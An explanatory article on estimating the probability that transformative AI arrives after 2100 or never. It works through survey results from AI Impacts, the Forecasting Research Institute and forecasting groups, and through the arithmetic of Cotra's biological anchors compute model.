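# The probability that transformative AI never arrives or arrives after 2100

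## What "never or after 2100" covers

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers and forecasting groups have tried for at least a decade to estimate when it, or something similar, will arrive. Newspapers usually quote only the year by which a forecast puts the chance at 50%. Most forecasts also leave some probability beyond the end of the century, and part of that may be the probability that such AI never arrives. The residual is the total probability that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2100, whether it arrives later or never does.

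### The milestones

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It covers AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Software that makes offices somewhat more productive does not qualify. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds so similar. The definition is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared several rival definitions and found it far from obvious what a change on that scale would consist of.

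LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by its capabilities. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines AGI as one or more programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This definition allows a higher cost than Davidson's but requires better performance.

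People also commonly use "AGI" more loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The pollsters described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. For those respondents, the probability that AGI never arrives or arrives after 2100 is zero, whatever they expect of the economy in 2100.

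Two further milestones come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, without human help, can do any task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor is the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" with both definitions, so a robot surgeon counts even if no hospital buys one. The core definition of HLMI has not changed since the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

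If one milestone cannot happen until another has, the stricter one is at least as likely to arrive after 2100 or never. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found that attendees surveyed at conferences in 2018 expected stricter milestones later. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of AI able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years.

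This reasoning needs milestones that nest in this way, and the ones in common use often do not. HLMI and full automation of labor are nearly the same event, yet respondents in the newest round gave even odds of the first by 2042 and the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap in their own data but suspected the framing of the questions, among other things. AGI and transformative AI do not nest either. Human-level machines might change little, and AI might transform the world without matching humans at everything. Karnofsky's longer definition of transformative AI, which LessWrong quotes, includes systems that do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, so research machines useless at nursing or plumbing could qualify if their inventions changed the world enough. A residual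 for AGI is therefore evidence about the residual for transformative AI, but cannot simply replace it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, separates three targets that forecasters tend to conflate: technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Transformative AI concerns the transformation of society, which can come long after the technical capability that HLMI describes.

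### The curve and its ceiling

A forecaster's beliefs about timing fit into one curve. Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of year t. The curve starts near zero and never falls, since an arrival cannot un-happen. The residual is what remains above it at the end of the century:

R = 1 − F(2100)

A forecaster who gives 80% by 2100 has a residual of 20%. How that 20% divides depends on where the curve goes afterwards. Call the level that it approaches in the very long run L. If L is 100%, arrival is certain and only the date is open. If L is lower, the gap between L and 100% is the probability of "never":

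never = 1 − L

later = L − F(2100)

Two invented curves show how much the residual can hide.

| | Curve that must reach 100% | Curve that levels off at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived by 2050 | 45% | 45% |
| Arrived by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Arrived by 2200 | 97% | 85% |
| Residual at 2100 | 20% | 20% |
| of which later | 20% | 5% |
| of which never | 0% | 15% |

Up to 2100 nobody could tell the two forecasters apart. By 2200 one has 3% left and the other still has 15%.

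Much of the published evidence comes from curves of the kind in the first column because the survey method can produce no other kind. In one version of its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) asked in how many years respondents expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of full automation of labor. Someone who thinks the probability will never exceed 85% cannot truthfully give a number of years for 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023. For a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years, so a few people entered enormous numbers, perhaps because they could not enter "never". The survey team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. A gamma curve always rises to 100%, which assigns "never" a probability of zero whatever the respondent believed. Adamczewski points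 out that respondents only entered numbers and did not see the curves fitted to them.

Davidson gives an initial weight of 10% to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, or 20% in his low-end version, so his cumulative probability of AGI has a ceiling below 100%. He acknowledges that he set these weights by intuition, but critics can see them and change them.

"After 2100" and "never" need separate probabilities because different evidence changes them. A slowdown in chip manufacturing delays transformative AI without changing the probability that it eventually arrives, while a convincing argument that no computer can do some essential kind of thinking lowers that probability. The two outcomes also affect the value of safety work done today. If transformative AI arrives in 2120, that work will have been early but some of it may still be useful, whereas if it never arrives, any of the work that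 served no other purpose will have been wasted.

The year 2100 is only a round number that people who write questionnaires and build models find convenient. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about arrival "before 2100", and Davidson carried his estimates to 2100. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* is the best-known model of the computing power that such AI would need, ran her projections from 2025 to 2100. The AI Impacts surveys never asked respondents about 2100. Their fixed-date questions stop 40 or 50 years ahead, and analysts read the figure for 2100 off the fitted curve. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* analyses a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) gave advanced AI a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, which extends well past the cutoff. A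 forecaster whose even-chance date is 2095 puts almost half of her probability on "never or after 2100" without being a sceptic.

### Five branches

Transformative AI could fail to arrive by 2100 for five separate reasons, the branches of the residual.

Transformative AI might be physically impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, in which case no amount of money or talent would produce it. Few researchers say this about AGI; 3.9% did in the poll that Playtech reports.

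Transformative AI may instead be possible but need more computation than anyone will have before 2100. Cotra's "evolution anchor" is the hypothesis that training it takes as much computation as all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. Her median estimate for this is roughly 10^41 FLOP (arithmetic operations), according to a summary of her report by the research institute Epoch AI. Google trained its 2022 language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 17 orders of magnitude less. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would close part of that gap. If they did not close enough of it by 2100, transformative AI would still be possible but would arrive later.

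Capable machines could also exist without changing the economy much. For example, software might be able to do the whole job of any accountant or lawyer in countries whose laws still require a human to prepare and sign every document. Near the end of the century, slow adoption alone could push transformative AI past 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten years. With a ten-year gap, AI that reached the 90% level in 2095 would not transform the economy until 2105. AGI would then have arrived before 2100 by that blog's definition, but transformative AI would still count as "never or after 2100".

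A catastrophe could also come before transformative AI and delay it past 2100 or prevent it entirely. For example, a nuclear war that destroyed the chip factories and scattered the people who know how to run them could set the field back by generations.

Last, people may halt AI development. For example, governments could sign a treaty against training more capable models and have inspectors enforce it for the rest of the century. Some researchers are sympathetic to this. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A slowdown would only shift the curve to later dates, while a lasting stop would flatten it. A law that lets companies build such systems but restricts their use belongs under failure to transform the economy, because development continues.

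If transformative AI is impossible, it never arrives. The other four branches can lead to either "never" or "after 2100". A war could kill everyone or set humanity back eighty years, and a treaty could lapse in 2110 or hold permanently. The branches also overlap, since a disaster might lead governments to sign the treaty, so forecasters can't simply add up five separate estimates. Some forecasters also don't have a specific reason for all of the residual probability. Astral Codex Ten's author gives AGI a 75% chance by 2045 and attributes the remaining 25% largely to the possibility that he is wrong about everything.

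### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many published figures are conditional on something else being true. AI Impacts told respondents to forecast HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but gave no such instruction for full automation of labor. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's model also leaves out events from outside the field that could hamper development. Conditional figures like these omit most or all of the chance that a catastrophe prevents or delays transformative AI, so an unconditional estimate has to add it back.

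Take an invented forecaster who gives transformative AI a 90% chance by 2100, provided that no disaster wrecks scientific research first. She puts the chance of such a disaster at 10%, and thinks that even then the AI would have a 30% chance of arriving by 2100. Her overall probability is

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84

so her residual is 16%, where the conditional figure suggested 10%. Suppose she adds that, if the AI does come before 2100, it is as likely as not to be here by 2050. That gives no more than 0.84 × 0.5, or 42%, by 2050. Anyone who quotes her as saying "50% by 2050" has dropped the residual without noticing.

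The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel for the chance of AGI before 2100, then for the date if it comes. Subtracting the first answer from 100% gives the probability of "never or after 2100", which the date alone doesn't provide. Forecasts can also be conditional on policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because a government can learn little from an unconditional forecast about the effects of its own choices. This approach suits the halt branch, where forecasters can estimate the probability of a treaty and the probability of arrival by 2100 if there is one.

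A forecaster can start with surveys and forecasting panels, noting the milestone and condition attached to each figure. Models of computing power and past technological progress then provide a check that depends less on question wording. Next, the forecaster can raise or lower the probability of particular branches based on arguments that AI is impossible or won't transform the economy, then add catastrophes and halts wherever the surveys and models omitted them. It makes sense to combine the branches into one total only after these steps, with "later" and "never" still separate, and then use that total to rank causes or set a budget.

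## Reading the residual from surveys and forecasting panels

Few survey organisers publish the residual, but readers can usually work it out if they know how the organisers defined the milestone, what they told respondents to assume, how far ahead they asked about, and whether respondents could answer "never".

### A panel that answered for 2100 directly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It used its strict definition of AGI, a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert said 80%, which leaves a residual of 20%.

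The institute also asked panelists to suppose that this does happen and to say when. Here the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates describe only the worlds in which AGI arrives before 2100. Let G(t) be the conditional curve that runs through them. The overall probability of arrival by year t is then

F(t) = 0.80 × G(t)

so the experts' overall probabilities are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An overall probability of 50% requires G(t) = 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional values for 2050 and 2065. On a straight line between those two dates,

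2050 + (12.5 / 25) × 15 = 2057.5

The panel's even-chance date is therefore about 2057. The panel gives AGI by 2050 a 40% probability, so saying that experts expect it by then overstates their view. The correction is larger at higher probabilities. An overall probability of 75% requires 93.75% on the conditional curve, which a straight line from 2065 to 2100 reaches only around 2091, though such a line is a crude guide over 35 years. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability of AGI by 2047 is 40%.

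This arithmetic treats the medians as if one person had given all of them, which can produce the wrong answer. In an invented panel of three, Ann is 99% sure that AGI will arrive before 2100 but gives only a 20% chance that, if it does, it comes by 2050. Ben's answers to the same two questions are 80% and 90%, and Carla's are 40% and 50%. The median answers, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own answers gives a probability of AGI by 2050 of about 20% for Ann, 72% for Ben and 20% for Carla, so the median is 20%. Multiplying the medians is exact when panelists who are surer of arrival also expect it sooner. That seems a fair guess about AI forecasters, so 2057 is a reasonable approximation. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

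The panelists were also forecasting a majority opinion about whether AGI had arrived. If AGI appeared in 2096 and the panel argued about it for five years, the answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's question would be "no". A majority could also declare AGI too early. Critics pointed out that the institute had blurred this distinction on another question, which asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, but the report presented that figure as the probability of the scenario itself. The institute restored the original wording after the criticism. For the AGI question the difference is probably small, since a late disagreement matters only if AGI arrives in the last few years of the century. But a catastrophe that scattered the panel would also prevent a majority verdict, and panelists were not told to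 exclude such events. The 20% should therefore include some allowance for disasters and for bans on development, although nobody knows how much thought each panelist gave to them.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underrates the pace of progress. In the same wave, the institute asked about a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that rates software tasks by how long they take human experts. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the experts generally underrate the pace of progress, their dates should be earlier and the "later" part of the residual should be smaller. The "never" part would change much less, because an error of a few months about software tasks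 is little evidence about wars, treaties or what is impossible in principle.

The panel's answers do not determine how the 20% divides between "later" and "never". The overall curve leaves 40% in 2065 and 20% in 2100, so the remaining probability halves in 35 years. At the same rate, 10% would remain in 2135 and 5% in 2170, and the whole residual would eventually count as "later", but the curve could equally level off above zero.

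### Two residuals from one group of researchers

AI Impacts surveys a wider group of published researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its latest round, which the group conducted in December 2024 and, according to Portfolio.hu (2026), published only in September 2026. The date by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had an even chance of arriving was 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 round. For full automation of labor, it was 2098, compared with 2116. Both dates have moved earlier since 2016, but unevenly. The HLMI date was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, while the full automation date rose from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 before falling to 2116 in 2023.

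The newest forecast for full automation gives an even chance by 2098, which leaves a residual of slightly less than 50% for "never or after 2100". In 2023, the even-chance date was 2116, so the residual was above 50%. For HLMI, an even chance by 2042 shows only that the residual is below 50%, and a better estimate needs the probability for a second year.

In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 survey round, the average HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 75% in 2100. Because the curve flattens as it rises, the true value should lie between 75% and 80%, which leaves a residual probability of 20% to 25% that HLMI arrives after 2100 or never. The curve for full automation reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (his recalculation differs from the published date by six years) and 80% in 2843. That puts it at about 45% in 2100, leaving a residual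 of about 55%.

So researchers from the same pool leave between a fifth and a quarter for one milestone and more than half for another that ought to be nearly identical. The even-chance dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and are still 56 years apart in the newest round. The instruction to assume undisrupted science, which only the HLMI questions carried, pushes in the right direction but is far too weak to account for the gap. Suppose both groups agreed that machines would reach this level by 2100 with 77% probability if nothing went wrong. For disruption alone to lower that to 45%, respondents would have to see a chance of about

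1 − 0.45 / 0.77 ≈ 42%

that some disaster holds automation back for the rest of the century. Even such gloom would not explain the early part of the curves. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation only by 2037, and a decade's delay at that stage can hardly come from fear of disaster.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before researchers gave a date for full automation, they had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. The HLMI respondents had to consider "every task" without naming any, and many may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one to automate.

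In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, closer to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the 93 years forecast for full automation. This supports the HLMI date less strongly than it seems to, because each researcher assessed only one area, and full automation requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

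Getting a single residual from these surveys requires combining respondents as well as questions. AI Impacts averages the fitted probabilities for each year, which leaves a residual of nearly 40% for the 2023 survey when tasks and occupations get equal weight. Adamczewski also weights them equally but takes the median respondent in each year. His combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, which leaves a residual of just over 20%. The choice between 20% and 40% therefore depends on whether to use the median or the mean, and he reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

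The two methods give different results because researchers' estimates vary widely. For 2103, the middle half of Adamczewski's combined sample runs from a 25% chance to a 100% chance, so a quarter of respondents leave at least 75% for later dates or never. How pessimistic that quarter is affects the mean but not the median. Researchers are even more divided on full automation. Their probabilities for 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so hardly anyone's own residual is close to the average of about 55%. That average is closer to a measure of how many researchers are in the doubtful group. A forecaster who adopts it is in effect saying that she can't tell which group is right.

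The wording of the question also affects the residual. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents were given dates and asked for probabilities, while the others were given probabilities and asked for dates. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, or by 2063. The median respondent asked for dates expected a 90% chance within 50 years, or by 2073. No plausible view of the 2060s would raise the probability by forty points in ten years. The respondents who supplied dates leave less than 10% for arrival after 2100 or never, and those who supplied probabilities very likely leave a good deal more. Answering "in how many years will this be 90% likely?" means accepting that the probability will reach 90%, which may push people towards predicting arrival. Answers about fixed dates are therefore better evidence for the residual, although the dates in the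 survey stopped decades short of 2100.

Curve fitting introduces another, smaller error. A gamma curve has too few parameters to pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and when it fits badly it tends to miss one of the outer ones. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which shrinks the remaining doubt from 10% to 0.02%. He judges more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he replaced them with curves that pass through every answer, the overall result barely moved, so the fitting has fairly little effect on the total residual for 2100. It does distort how that residual is split between "after 2100" and "never". His replacement curves also eventually rise to 100%, and AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, so the newest figures leave no more room for "never" than the old ones.

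Other writers mostly quote the date for HLMI, which implies a smaller residual than the date for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

The newest sample also has weaknesses. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the 2023 response rate as 15% and defends the method by noting that another large survey of AI researchers got only 4%. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but the comparison is fair. It also thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples. If such people expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey overstates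 the residual. The replies were also about 21 months old when they appeared.

### Questionnaires with a "never" box

An older questionnaire, sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, let them answer "never". The median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That implies a residual below 10%, lower than most later surveys found, even though no machine could hold a conversation at the time. Someone who answers "never" for the date of a 90% chance means only that the probability will never get that high, and may still think AGI more likely than not. If an analyst excludes such answers before calculating a median date, the date will be earlier and the residual smaller than the respondents as a group believe.

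In the October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 3.9% said that AGI cannot be achieved, 22.3% said that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, Playtech reports. The remaining 30% or so chose a longer period or gave no estimate. Even if all of them expected AGI after 2100, the "never or after 2100" share would be at most 34%, and the true share is probably far smaller.

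These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is impossible would sensibly pick the date she considers most likely, and the results would not show her doubt. The 3.9% is therefore likely to be lower than the average researcher's probability of "never". It also represents only four people. If the 103 respondents were a random sample of all AI researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, but there is little reason to think they were. Playtech says that participants had published or contributed to papers (including preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed) and that 43.7% came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. It gives no response rate and does not say how Cybernews found the participants. Cybernews covers security risks, so it might attract people with strong views on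 AI in either direction.

Of the same researchers, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. That is hard to reconcile with the two-thirds who think AGI is already here or will be within five years, unless many of them expect the breakthrough very soon. Answers like these are a reason not to rely on the fine detail of a small online poll.

Questions that give no date are even harder to use. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) describes, 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of the residual, because someone who gives AGI a 95% chance should disagree that it is inevitable, and someone who agrees may be thinking of the year 2300.

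### Forecasters in 2022

Before its current panel, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months in 2022 forecasting and trying to persuade each other. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 74.8% chance by 2100 and the median expert 85%, according to Hadshar, who analysed the results with the institute. That leaves residuals of about 25% and 15%. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered, and just five of those experts specialised in AI. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

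These figures had changed little by the 2026 panel. The superforecasters' figure fell from 25% to 20% and the experts' rose from 15% to 20%, over three and a half years in which AI improved faster than most of them had expected. The people and definitions differ, so this is loose evidence, but it suggests that forecasters put about a fifth of their probability on transformative AI arriving after 2100 or never, for reasons that have little to do with the latest models.

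The residual depends heavily on the milestone, as another tournament question shows. Forecasters estimated the chance that, in some year up to 2100, world output would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The organisers treated growth on that scale as the mark of transformative AI. The median superforecaster gave it 2.75% and the median expert 19%, so the residuals are about 97% and 81%. The typical superforecaster therefore thought that Bostrom would probably see AGI this century, but that the world economy was very unlikely to grow that fast by 2100.

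Those low numbers are somewhat suspect. After the tournament, the institute asked participants about the same growth threshold twice. The median superforecaster gave it 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the median expert gave it 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If the economy crosses the threshold by 2070, it has also crossed it by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. If the same people answered both versions, some of them must have contradicted themselves. One version used the term "transformative AI" and the other referred only to output, and the mention of AI may have made participants think of a way such growth could happen. Participants earned nothing for accuracy in this follow-up and did not discuss it with each other.

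In the same year, eleven members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on public prediction platforms, gave transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100, provided that no catastrophe came first. They gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100 without that condition. To combine their answers, they dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts than an ordinary average does. The residual is 19% with the condition and 27% without it. Catastrophe may account for part of the difference, but the two questions also defined the milestone differently, so nobody can say how much.

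Individual members' estimates ranged from 45% to 99.5% for transformative AI and from 45% to 80% for AGI. The five members without a long involvement in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, gave higher figures, 86% for transformative AI and 77% for AGI, so that involvement does not seem to have inflated the group's numbers. Hadshar notes that by January 2023 the group's estimate for AGI by 2100 stood at 81%, but that AGI was now defined as a system that can pass as human under hostile questioning, even against a very able person with experts to consult. Because the definition changed, the rise from 73% cannot be read as a change of mind.

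### The questions side by side

In the table, "by a lower probability" means that respondents could express doubt about arrival only by giving a probability below 100% for 2100. The AI Impacts residuals come from fitted curves.

| Survey | Milestone | Condition | Horizon | Could respondents say "never"? | Residual at 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AGI, in the view of most panelists | None for the 80%; arrival before 2100 for the dates | Before 2100 | By a lower probability | 20% |
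| Grace and colleagues, HLMI, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 40 years, or the year of a 90% chance | No | 20–25% |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation, 2023 | The same for every occupation | None | 50 years, or the year of a 90% chance | No | About 55% |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, December 2024 | As in 2023 | As in 2023 | Even-chance date 2042 | No | Below 50% |
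| AI Impacts, full automation, December 2024 | As in 2023 | As in 2023 | Even-chance date 2098 | No | Just under 50% |
| Questionnaire to four expert groups, 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | Science continues undisrupted | Year of a 90% chance | Yes | Below 10% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | None reported | Periods of years | Yes | 3.9% to 34% of respondents |
| Tech Brew, 2025 | AGI | None reported | No date | Only by rejecting "inevitably" | None can be derived |
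| Tournament, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | None | 2100 | By a lower probability | Superforecasters 25%, experts 15% |
| Tournament, 2022 | World output 15% above its previous peak | None | 2100 | By a lower probability | Superforecasters 97%, experts 81% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Transformative AI | No earlier catastrophe | 2100 | By a lower probability | 19% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AGI | None | 2100 | By a lower probability | 27% |

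For AGI, 20% is a defensible starting point. It comes from the most recent group to give an unconditional forecast for the whole century, and the 2022 superforecasters and Samotsvety gave figures close to it. The figure for transformative AI should probably be higher, because AGI could exist for decades before it changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The tournament's 97% is too high, since AI could bring about a change of that size without ever pushing growth past 15% in a single year. The possibility that machines short of AGI could speed up research enormously is a reason for a lower figure. The choice of a figure between 20% and 97% depends on what the forecaster believes about AI and the economy, which most of these questionnaires did not cover.

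## Reading the residual from compute and trend models

The reasons behind a model's forecast are easier to see than those behind a panel's. A modeller has to write down how much computation transformative AI needs, how fast the supply will grow and where the growth will stop. A reader can then trace the probability left over in 2100 to particular inputs, usually one or two that the modeller set by judgment. When a panel gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100, outsiders cannot tell what makes up the other 20%.

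### Cotra's six hypotheses

The most influential of these models is now mainly of historical interest. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when an AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative model, a single system whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that Cotra's best guesses gave an 8% chance of this by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, which leaves a residual of 22%.

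Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so she estimated the computation that went into producing one in several ways. Her estimates differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, depending on what she counts as part of producing a brain.

The lowest estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more examples than children do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then excluded the amounts of computation that companies had already tried. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around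 $1 million to train, and if that or a little more had been enough for transformative AI, somebody would presumably have built it. After this adjustment, her median was 10^28 FLOP.

Three of the hypotheses, which together hold most of the weight, imagine an ordinary neural network scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its training cost is

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the network performs per subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put F at about 10^16. H is the horizon, roughly the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. D is the number of periods of this length in the network's training, and it grows with the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values). She expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

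A network that only predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that must learn to master new skills over several months may need a horizon of a year. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, and about one stretch per parameter, the formula gives

10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 10^38 FLOP

which is her long-horizon median. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into short, medium and long versions, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

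The genome hypothesis keeps the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The last hypothesis, the evolution anchor, is based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median with 2020 algorithms | Median with 2100 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
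| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 10^36 |
| More than any of these | 10% | – | – |

The last row covers the possibility that all six hypotheses are too low. Cotra could not say how much computation transformative AI would need in that case, so she assumed that nobody would develop it before 2100. She called this assumption "somewhat conservative".

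### Where the 22% comes from

Three trends then make the required computation easier to afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a maximum total reduction that ranged from about 100-fold for the lifetime hypothesis to 100,000-fold for evolution. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and, as Epoch AI describes it, level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, double about every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and then grow with that economy at 3% a year.

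These inputs are enough for a rough estimate of what a project could afford in 2100. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP for $1 million works out at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and a millionfold improvement makes that 10^23. One percent of American GDP was about $200 billion when Cotra wrote, and 80 years of 3% growth multiply it by 10.6, to about $2.1 trillion. The largest affordable training run is therefore

2.1 × 10^12 dollars × 10^23 FLOP per dollar ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

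That is about 20 times the long-horizon median for 2100 and 7,000 times the medium-horizon median, but only a fifth of the evolution median. Cotra's distribution for the evolution hypothesis is so wide that, even with a fifth of the median, the chance of having enough compute is only a little below one half. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, a blog post using values read from the report's chart, puts the evolution curve at about 50% in 2100 and every other hypothesis at 70% or more.

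The chart readings allow an approximate breakdown of the 22%, if the long-horizon hypothesis is the one at 70%.

| Source | Weight | Chance of falling short in 2100 | Points of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10% | 100%, by assumption | 10 |
| Evolution | 10% | About 50% | 5 |
| Long horizon | 15% | About 30% | 4.5 |
| The other four hypotheses | 65% | About 4% | 2.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 22 |

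Nearly half of the residual is therefore a number that Cotra chose directly. She thought that a reserve of 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. With 25%, the six hypotheses keep 75% of the weight instead of 90%, their share of the residual falls from 12 points to 10, and the total rises to 35%. She could also see how someone might give only a one-in-three chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or a cheaper one is right, where she gave 80%. A sceptic who adopts that figure and the 25% reserve has about 42% left for evolution, which makes the residual

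0.25 + 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.09 ≈ 49%

where 0.09 is the average shortfall of the five cheaper hypotheses. Two reasonable people could use this model and disagree about the residual by a factor of more than two without disputing anything about chips or budgets.

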